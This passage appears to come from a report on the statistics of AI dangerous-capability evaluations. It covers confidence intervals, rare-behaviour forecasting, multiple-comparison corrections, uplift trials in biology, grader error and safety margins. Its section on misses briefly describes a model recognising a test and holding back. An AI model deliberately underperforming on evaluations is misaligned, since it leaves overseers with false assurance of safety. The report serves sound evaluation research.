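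For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better near zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After 20 straight failures, the upper limit of both is about 16 percent. The exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives 17 percent, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative because its intervals contain the true rate more often than their stated confidence level implies.

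For a claim of safety, the exact method's extra caution may be worth somewhat more false alarms. It keeps the chance of wrongly ruling out a dangerous rate at or below the stated level whatever the true rate is, while the other methods can exceed that level for some true rates. With zero successes, the methods differ so little that the choice rarely matters, and any of them is far better than an error bar of zero.

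Evaluators also have to say which quantity an error bar describes. A model's score on a fixed set of questions differs from its score on all the similar questions someone might ask. *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals because the test questions are only a sample. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

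A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is nearly always about the wider population of tasks, because attackers don't choose their tasks from the developer's test. NIST uses results from 22 language models on three tests to show how a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty can narrow the wider intervals. This narrowing depends on additional assumptions about the questions. It also depends on the test resembling the population of interest, which can't be checked using error bars.

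### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

When a direct test would need hundreds of thousands of trials, researchers can try to estimate the probability of a rare event from data on more common ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this approach, which is similar to how engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

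A prompt that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Their method measures that chance for each prompt in a test set, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest chances. After a mathematical transformation, these highest chances tend to rise along a straight line as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to a much larger set.

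A test of the method compared forecasts from small samples with results from the full set of up to 100,000 generated prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. When forecasting the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000 from a sample of only 900, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, that figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution.

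Angell and colleagues study a narrower question, the chance that one particular prompt produces a harmful response. They sent 313 harmful requests to several small models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. Some of that rise may come from grading errors, since an automated grader that wrongly marked one response in 10,000 as harmful would by itself flag 63 percent of the requests. Measuring a very rare event therefore requires a grader whose error rate is lower than the rate of the event.

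Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating so many responses. They sample from an altered version of the model that behaves harmfully more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The ordinary test would need nearly 30,000 clean trials just to rule out such a rate. But a harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

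Both methods work best for short answers that a computer can generate and grade quickly. The methods would be much harder to apply to a network attack that takes an agent hours, or to a person's laboratory work. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, while widely used models answer billions of prompts a day. They also assumed that prompts after release would resemble those in the test, but attackers have good reason to write different ones.

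A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can still be useful if the predicted rate is 1,000 times lower than the rate that would make the model dangerous. If the two rates are closer, a developer that considers a miss worse than a false alarm could multiply the forecast by ten before comparing them.

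## Multiple comparisons and small trials with human participants

Developers usually judge a model by more than one test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran about 15 evaluations of the model's abilities in biology and AI research. Each test can give a wrong result, so the chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of tests.

Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^10, or 59.9 percent, so the chance of at least one is 40.1 percent. That chance is usually lower when the tests overlap, and it would stay at 5 percent if all ten always gave the same result.

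### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent across ten tests, an evaluator runs each one at 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, so the 5 percent limit holds even if the tests aren't independent.

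The correction makes misses more common. In a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is about 2.80 standard errors, the test has 80 percent power, meaning that it misses the difference 20 percent of the time. At the 0.5 percent level, the cutoff rises to 2.81, which is almost exactly the true difference, so the test misses it about half the time.

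The next table extends this calculation to other numbers of tests. The last column gives the sample size needed to restore 80 percent power, as a multiple of the original sample size.

| Independent tests | Chance of any false alarm, uncorrected | Corrected level for each test | Chance that a corrected test misses the effect | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1% | 41% | 1.5 |
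| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 0.1% | 69% | 2.2 |

Evaluators can often afford a sample 1.7 times as large when a test is automated, but in a trial with human participants that may mean recruiting and paying dozens more people.

### Which claims need a correction

These calculations assume a model is harmless unless the tests show otherwise. If the default assumption is that the model is dangerous, the 5 percent threshold limits the rate of missed dangers instead of false alarms, and whether a correction for multiple comparisons is needed depends on what the developer concludes from the tests.

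Suppose the developer tests for ten dangerous capabilities and will release the model only if every test rules its capability out. A model with only one of them gets released only if the test for that capability is wrong, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The other nine tests can only lower the chance of release. The chance of wrongful clearance therefore stays at or below 5 percent without any correction, however many tests the developer adds.

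Each added test makes false alarms more common. If ten independent tests each clear a harmless model 80 percent of the time, the model passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. For a harmless model to pass all ten 80 percent of the time, each test would need to clear it about 98 percent of the time. A Bonferroni correction would raise the number of false alarms further, and the developer already has the protection it provides.

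The developer does need a correction if it claims separately that the model lacks each capability, because a reader may rely on any one of those claims. If the model has all ten capabilities, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level will produce at least one false claim of absence 40 percent of the time. With the correction, ruling out a success rate of one in 100 takes 528 clean trials for each capability instead of 299.

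Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out the Bonferroni correction for this situation, and also a less strict one called the Simes correction. In the Simes correction, the evaluator sorts the ten results from strongest to weakest, then compares the strongest with 0.5 percent, the next with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent. Suppose that on each of the ten tests, a dangerous model would do as badly as this one only 4 percent of the time. None meets the Bonferroni standard, but the last meets its Simes cutoff of 5 percent. This is evidence that the model lacks at least one of the capabilities, but the evaluator needs further steps to say which.

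### Successive versions and late choices

Developers also repeat their tests on each new version of a model. If ten successive versions are all dangerous and each test has a 5 percent chance of clearing its version, the developer has a 40 percent chance of clearing at least one of them. To limit the total chance of a miss to 5 percent, the developer can divide that 5 percent among the versions. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can allow a 2.5 percent chance for the first and 1.25 percent for the second, then halve the allowance for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. To rule out a success rate of one in 100, the first version would then need 368 trials without a success, and the tenth would need 988.

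A developer that minimizes expected loss doesn't need such a budget, because the losses from separate releases add up, and choosing the best pass mark for each release also gives the lowest total. A budget makes more sense for someone who wants to limit the chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If each of 50 releases carries an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 39.5 percent.

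Researchers can also make many comparisons without intending to, by deciding how to analyze their data after seeing it. Suppose a study measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If the researchers report whichever outcome looks most reassuring, they will clear a dangerous model about 23 percent of the time. Someone looking for danger can make the opposite mistake by reporting whichever outcome looks most alarming. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers record their main outcome and planned analysis before seeing the results.

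### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

A dispute over the Bonferroni correction followed one of the first large trials of uplift in biology. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions directly.

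Each participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time taken or how difficult people found the tasks.

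OpenAI ran one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement, on each outcome for each task and group. None of the 50 comparisons (five outcomes, five tasks and two groups) was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

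Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction had hidden a worrying effect. Marcus sees Bonferroni as a guard against researchers trying many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one works. The one obvious question in OpenAI's study was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and Marcus thought OpenAI should have answered it with a single uncorrected test. Marcus also objected that each condition had only 25 people, and that failing to find a significant effect doesn't prove there is none.

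With 25 people per condition, an uncorrected one-sided test has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is already a large effect. Correcting for 50 comparisons reduces that power to about 25 percent.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for correcting for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, 50 independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 92 percent of the time. OpenAI had presented accuracy as one of five outcomes, so anyone who singled it out afterward was choosing an analysis after the results were known, even if it was the natural one to choose. OpenAI also disclosed the uncorrected result and didn't claim to have shown that GPT-4 was safe. It said that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information and that the study could detect only very large effects. It also warned that standard statistical methods mainly guard against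 false positives, while in this field false negatives could be much more harmful. OpenAI kept the sample small partly because each new participant would learn something about creating biological threats.

Some of Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and experts with GPT-4 did better on this measure in all five tasks. Marcus compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five. Marcus also notes that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, and 1 of 25 without it did. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur about 17 percent of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons.

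Marcus was still right about the main question. OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. A false alarm would mostly have led to another study, while a miss could have left a real danger unexamined, so a lenient significance level made sense. OpenAI could have named total accuracy in advance as its main outcome, tested it without a correction, and corrected only the more detailed comparisons. A significant result would not have shown that the uplift was large enough to matter, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous.

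A parallel study by RAND also found no significant effect. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that neither was conclusive and that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. Partway through, it added a team with extensive experience of language models, and that team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND inferred that team makeup mattered more than access to a chatbot. When teams differ this much, a trial this small can easily miss a moderate effect of the chatbot.

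### The laboratory trial with novices

Both of these studies measured what people could write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited. The research organization Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. People with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with safer stand-ins for dangerous materials. Active Site gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used the models.

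The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not triple novices' chance of success, and it excludes the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example. It can't exclude the possibility that the models doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters.

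The interval is wide because so few people finished. Active Site had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them, and recruited enough people for 90 percent power to detect that difference. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's low success rate, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling.

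Active Site also compared the groups on four of the individual tasks. Unlike OpenAI, it did not correct for these comparisons, because it considered each task a separate skill and thought a correction would be too conservative. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without. If the models made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and would occur 2.5 percent of the time. That result is significant at the 5 percent level but would not be after a correction for four tasks, which lowers the level to 1.25 percent. Leaving out the correction suits a trial meant to detect signs of danger, as long as readers can see how many comparisons the researchers made.

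After the trial began, the researchers replaced their preregistered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They also lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value, to match what their own staff could achieve. They made both changes before learning which participants had used the models, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favor either group.

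After seeing the main result, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model to get a more precise estimate. It suggests that AI assistance multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers put the probability that AI assistance helps at all at 85.5 percent, and the interval implies roughly a one in eight chance that it at least doubles the success rate. Because this analysis was not part of the original plan, it deserves less weight than a preregistered one, though other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates.

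Studies of computer-based tasks have found clearer effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is about as high as the top end of the laboratory trial's interval, although the first compares odds and the second compares success rates.

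One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical skill that people can't get from text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. The new analysis found that only 29 used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so practical skill may have been less of a barrier than the original figures suggested.

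Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and concluded that a new trial could show more uplift. This is plausible, but they formed the hypothesis after seeing a disappointing result, and only a new trial can test whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

Few companies have published trials with human participants. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with one. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

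In the trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic stated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The 2.8 threshold works like the margin in a non-inferiority trial.

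| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4's measured uplift was below 2.8, but the trial was too small to show that its true uplift was also below 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.8. If the figures are 95 percent margins of error, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic rightly considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

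The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives an upper limit of about 2.6 or 3.0, so whether the trial ruled out an uplift of 2.8 depends on what the ± figures mean. Based on this trial and other tests, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the protections. It acknowledged that participants had used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4.

The fivefold mark was impossible to reach, because the internet group averaged 25 percent and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Anyone who compared Opus 4's 2.53-fold uplift with the fivefold mark alone would have thought the model much further from danger than it was.

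The laboratory trial shows how easily a verdict near a margin can change. Its upper limit of 2.62 is just below Anthropic's margin of 2.8, although Anthropic had not set that margin for this trial. Another common formula for the interval gives 2.83, just above the margin. With that formula, one more success in the model group would have raised the limit to 3.3.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. It preregistered two thresholds that would signal an important increase in capability: an average score more than twice the internet group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the internet group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so they met neither threshold. The ratio of scores would have exceeded two if the internet group's average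 had been just over half a percentage point lower.

In Anthropic's similar trials with earlier models, the uplift was 1.32 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.82 times for Opus 4. Results are hard to compare across models because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and only two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time also raised the internet group's score, so Anthropic compared each model only with the internet group from its own trial. Anthropic described its marks as highly conservative and said it might revise them. If it does, it should publish the new marks before the next trial, since a change made after a result just short of a mark could look like an attempt to avoid an alarm.

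The trials for Mythos 5 in 2026 were even smaller. In one, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Even if all seven had outscored all three, that result would occur by chance once in 120 trials. It would be significant at the 5 percent level, but not after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. In another trial, five teams of three people planned biological attacks with the model's help. Anthropic summarized the results in words, such as "moderate-to-high uplift", and weighed them with other evidence.

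Anthropic's strongest sign that Mythos 5 might have reached the higher of the company's two levels for biology came from an exercise in defending crops against disease. Three generalist biologists and three specialists each worked with the model and an expert in using it. Two of the generalists outperformed all three specialists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, a result at least this favorable to the generalists would occur one time in five. Nobody worked without the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much the model helped.

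## Misses that more trials do not prevent

A model with a true success rate of one in 100 would fail all 299 trials of a test only 5 percent of the time. This 5 percent is the calculated miss rate, and it covers only chance. The total miss rate is the probability that the whole procedure clears a dangerous model for any reason. It is higher because the evaluators may have set the model up badly, chosen the wrong tasks or graded successes as failures, and the model may have held back. Such problems usually affect many trials at once, so running more trials mostly repeats them.

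### Other reasons a capable model can fail

The best-documented problem is weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. At first it exploited 5 percent of them. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and instructions, known as scaffolding, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times.

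*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI abilities, argues that a result reported without its elicitation setup describes only one test configuration. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which changing the setup mattered much more on some tasks than switching to a newer model. In October 2024, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

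Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on its capabilities, because someone may later find a better elicitation method. They allow a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to find the capabilities that attackers could find. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of it if someone steals the model. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on which attackers the developer is worried about.

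The tasks may also differ from real misuse. Kaur notes that a clean result puts an upper limit on a model's success rate only for the kind of task tested. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries, prompts from two public test sets were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test sets therefore don't resemble ordinary use, but they could still resemble attackers' prompts, which Kaur could not check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that biological and chemical tests usually examine one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, and says it is unclear whether these tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

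Finally, a model may recognize a test and do worse than it could. Its failures would then share one cause, and evaluators would learn little more from 10,000 of them than from ten. None of these possibilities is evidence that a particular model is dangerous. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

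### From 5 percent to 30 percent

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, and evaluators clear any model that fails all 299 trials. The table adds other sources of error one at a time. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the sources as independent.

| Source of error | Assumption | Total miss rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 299 trials | 5.0% |
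| Grading | The grader overlooks one success in five | 9.1% |
| Elicitation | 10% chance that the setup hides the ability completely | 18.2% |
| Tasks | 10% chance that the tasks don't require the dangerous ability | 26.3% |
| Underperformance | 5% chance that the model holds back throughout | 30.0% |

Ten times as many trials would nearly eliminate the first two sources of error but lower the total only to 23 percent.

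The difference can change a decision. Suppose the developer starts from even odds and a harmless model would fail every trial. A clean result lowers the probability of danger to 4.7 percent using the calculated miss rate, but only to 23 percent using the total miss rate. With a loss ratio of 10, release is acceptable only below 9.1 percent. A developer using the calculated rate would therefore release the model, while one using the total rate would not, however many trials were added.

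Using the calculated rate alone assumes that every other source of error is zero. The added percentages are also guesses, and a developer could object to them for that reason, but they are more plausible than zero.

### Positive controls

Evaluators can replace some of this guesswork with a measurement by running a positive control. They apply the same procedure to a model they already know has the capability and count how often they detect it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate, without which nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a negative result is.

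For a control to be useful, evaluators must repeat the whole procedure many times. If they detect the capability in seven of ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is 7 to 65 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that they miss it less than 5 percent of the time, they would need 59 detections in a row.

They should also run the procedure on a model that lacks the capability. If Kaur's expert attack campaign succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models instead of 10 percent, one failed campaign would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by only a third, because failure would be rare for both dangerous and acceptable models. A developer that reported only the 90 percent success rate against dangerous models would make the campaign look more informative than it is.

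The UK institute's simulated company network had something close to a positive control, because Astra succeeded in every completed run. The test could therefore detect the ability, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. But a setup that suits Astra may not suit Sol. A control also can't show whether the new model is holding back when the reference model did not, and Kaur notes that in that case the control makes the test look better than it is.

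### Automated graders

Evaluators often use a language model to grade thousands of responses. Suppose the grader flags a share *t* of the harmful responses and a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true share of harmful responses is *r*, the grader will flag a share *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *r* of all responses.

A lenient grader might catch 60 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. If 10 percent of a model's responses are harmful, the grader will flag only 6.9 percent of all responses. An evaluator who compares that figure directly with a 10 percent threshold will clear the model, and a larger test makes this mistake more likely.

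*Noisy but Valid* corrects the pass mark instead. People label a small set of responses, which the evaluators use to estimate *t* and *f*. The evaluators then set *r* to the dangerous rate and calculate *a*, the share that the grader would flag at that rate. They clear the model only if the flagged share is below

*a* − 1.645 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + *r*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*h* + (1 − *r*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*g*],

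where *N* is the number of machine-graded responses, and *h* and *g* are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labeled set. The first term under the root allows for chance in the large sample and the other two for uncertainty about the grader. With fewer human labels, the pass mark falls and the test becomes harder to pass. This keeps the chance of clearing a model at the dangerous rate close to 5 percent, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow.

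However, the method also produces more false alarms. The next table shows the results for a model that gives harmful responses 8 percent of the time, when the dangerous rate is 10 percent. People label 1,000 responses and the machine grades 10,000.

| Evidence | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70% |
| Grader that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 68% |
| Grader that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 99% |
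| The 90% and 5% grader, if its error rates were known exactly | Nearly 100% |

With the weaker grader, 10,000 extra grades are no better than the human labels alone. Nearly all the lost power comes from uncertainty about the grader's error rates, a loss that *Noisy but Valid* calls the "Oracle Gap". More human labels would narrow this gap. In the paper's experiments on toxic comments and chatbot responses, the method was more powerful than human labels alone when the grader was good. Methods that don't explicitly model the grader's errors were usually more powerful still, but evaluators learn less from them about the grader's quality.

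The method is weakest when successes are rare. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 1,000 human-labeled responses will contain only about ten successes, too few for a good estimate of how many the grader misses. The method's approximations may also become inaccurate in such cases, according to the paper. Evaluators could collect more successes from a positive control, if the grader grades both models' responses equally well.

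### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Evaluators usually allow for errors that nobody can measure well by adding a safety margin. They set the pass mark below the capability threshold, so that the test flags a model before it becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined the margin in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train without any improvements in technique. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for tests that would raise an alarm at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just under that alarm level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have only two-thirds of the effective compute at which the danger was expected to begin. Anthropic also relied on this margin in case evaluators had underestimated a model already in use. It would stop offering that model to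 new customers but expected that it would rarely have to withdraw it.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It wrote that its "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on rough predictions and observations instead. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's revised policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much models would improve. It also allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to test thoroughly. Longer intervals may reduce misses from weak elicitation, but they also give a model more time to improve before the next round.

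By May 2025, Anthropic required evidence that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Its policy left a margin for improvements in the months after testing, though Anthropic acknowledged that these were very difficult to estimate.

Barnett and Thiergart explain that such estimates can fail because a buffer works only if warning signs appear well before the danger. But both could appear together, and a better elicitation method could suddenly reveal both. Scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score 14-fold, from 5 to 71 percent, without any retraining. To allow for a similar jump in the infrastructure example, evaluators would have to rule out a success rate of about 0.7 percent instead of 10 percent, which would take more than 420 clean attempts instead of 29.

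### How late an alarm can come

Margins also have to allow for the delay between crossing a threshold and detecting it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. New AI systems move up the scale by one unit per period, and tests at each level may fail to detect that a system has reached it. If the detection rate is *k* per unit, the chance that a crossing is still undetected when a system is *d* units past the threshold is *e*^(−*kd*).

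| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Near zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | About 40% | 1.3 periods |

The last row has a shorter average lag than the second only because the average leaves out the many crossings that the tests never detect. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above level 6, where testing was very weak, the chance of missing it rose above 80 percent, even for the developer whose tests were strong at lower levels. Lowering the threshold made a miss much less likely.

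The same formula gives the margin needed between the alarm level and the danger. The results in the table correspond to detection rates of 2 per unit for strong tests and 0.5 per unit for weak ones. If the alarm level is one unit below the danger, the alarm will come too late 14 percent of the time with strong tests and 61 percent of the time with weak ones. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes a margin of 1.5 units with strong tests and six units with weak ones, which is more than the five units available below the threshold.

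These numbers are illustrative, since Bova and colleagues did not estimate detection rates for any real set of tests. Their model puts all danger on one scale and assumes there are no false alarms. They expect that some of their assumptions won't hold in practice.

### Whether a margin removes the value judgment

A defender of margins could argue that they remove most of the value judgment from the decision. Anthropic tested at fourfold intervals, so as a matter of arithmetic its buffer had to be larger than fourfold. A wide margin also makes the exact error tolerance less important. If a model is far below the pass mark and the evaluators have good evidence that their procedure works, two people with loss ratios of 10 and 100 will probably both release it.

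The opposing answer is that the value judgment now lies in choosing the size of the margin. The fourfold interval explains why the buffer was more than four, but not why it was six instead of five or ten. In the model of detection lags, strong tests need a margin of 1.5 units to limit the chance of a late alarm to 5 percent, and 2.3 units to limit it to 1 percent. Someone still has to choose between those chances, and a wider margin causes more false alarms. In the infrastructure test with 100 attempts, lowering the pass mark from five to three makes misses rarer. But for a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, half the dangerous rate, it also raises the chance of being flagged from 56 to 88 percent.

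The second answer is more convincing for models near the threshold, where the decision is hardest. A margin can make the value judgment unimportant for a model far from the threshold, but someone still has to decide how large the margin must be. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model to be "sufficiently below" the threshold, and people who use different loss ratios could disagree about whether a model meets that standard.

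## What company safety frameworks say about error

A developer could prevent some of that disagreement by publishing three numbers in advance: how often a model must succeed to count as dangerous, what test score will raise an alarm, and how large a chance of a wrong verdict it accepts. These would naturally go in its frontier safety framework, the policy that says which capabilities it tests for and how it responds when they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of these companies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with those descriptions.

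Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. OpenAI has two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, guides the company's own decisions about the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it said the older one was still the "foundation" of its approach.

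| Framework | Capability threshold | Pass mark | Standard of evidence | When the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Mostly in words, with figures for AI research | None set in advance | A "strong argument" for safety; no figures | Anthropic explains its judgment in a risk report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Mostly in words, with figures for AI research | Set in advance for automated tests; no figures given | "High precision and high recall"; no figures | An internal group can ask for a deeper investigation |
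| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In words | Set in advance for automated tests; no figures given | "Appropriate safety margins"; no figures | OpenAI may treat the model as over the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels | "Alert thresholds" below the critical levels | "Explicit determinations of risk acceptability" | Assessment and safeguards can begin below the critical level |

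Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules for judging capabilities include an error rate, a confidence level or a sample size, though both companies publish numbers about other things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's new system for monitoring models is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

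### What it means that a model "can" do something

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws useful in real operations. It reaches the Critical level for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help.

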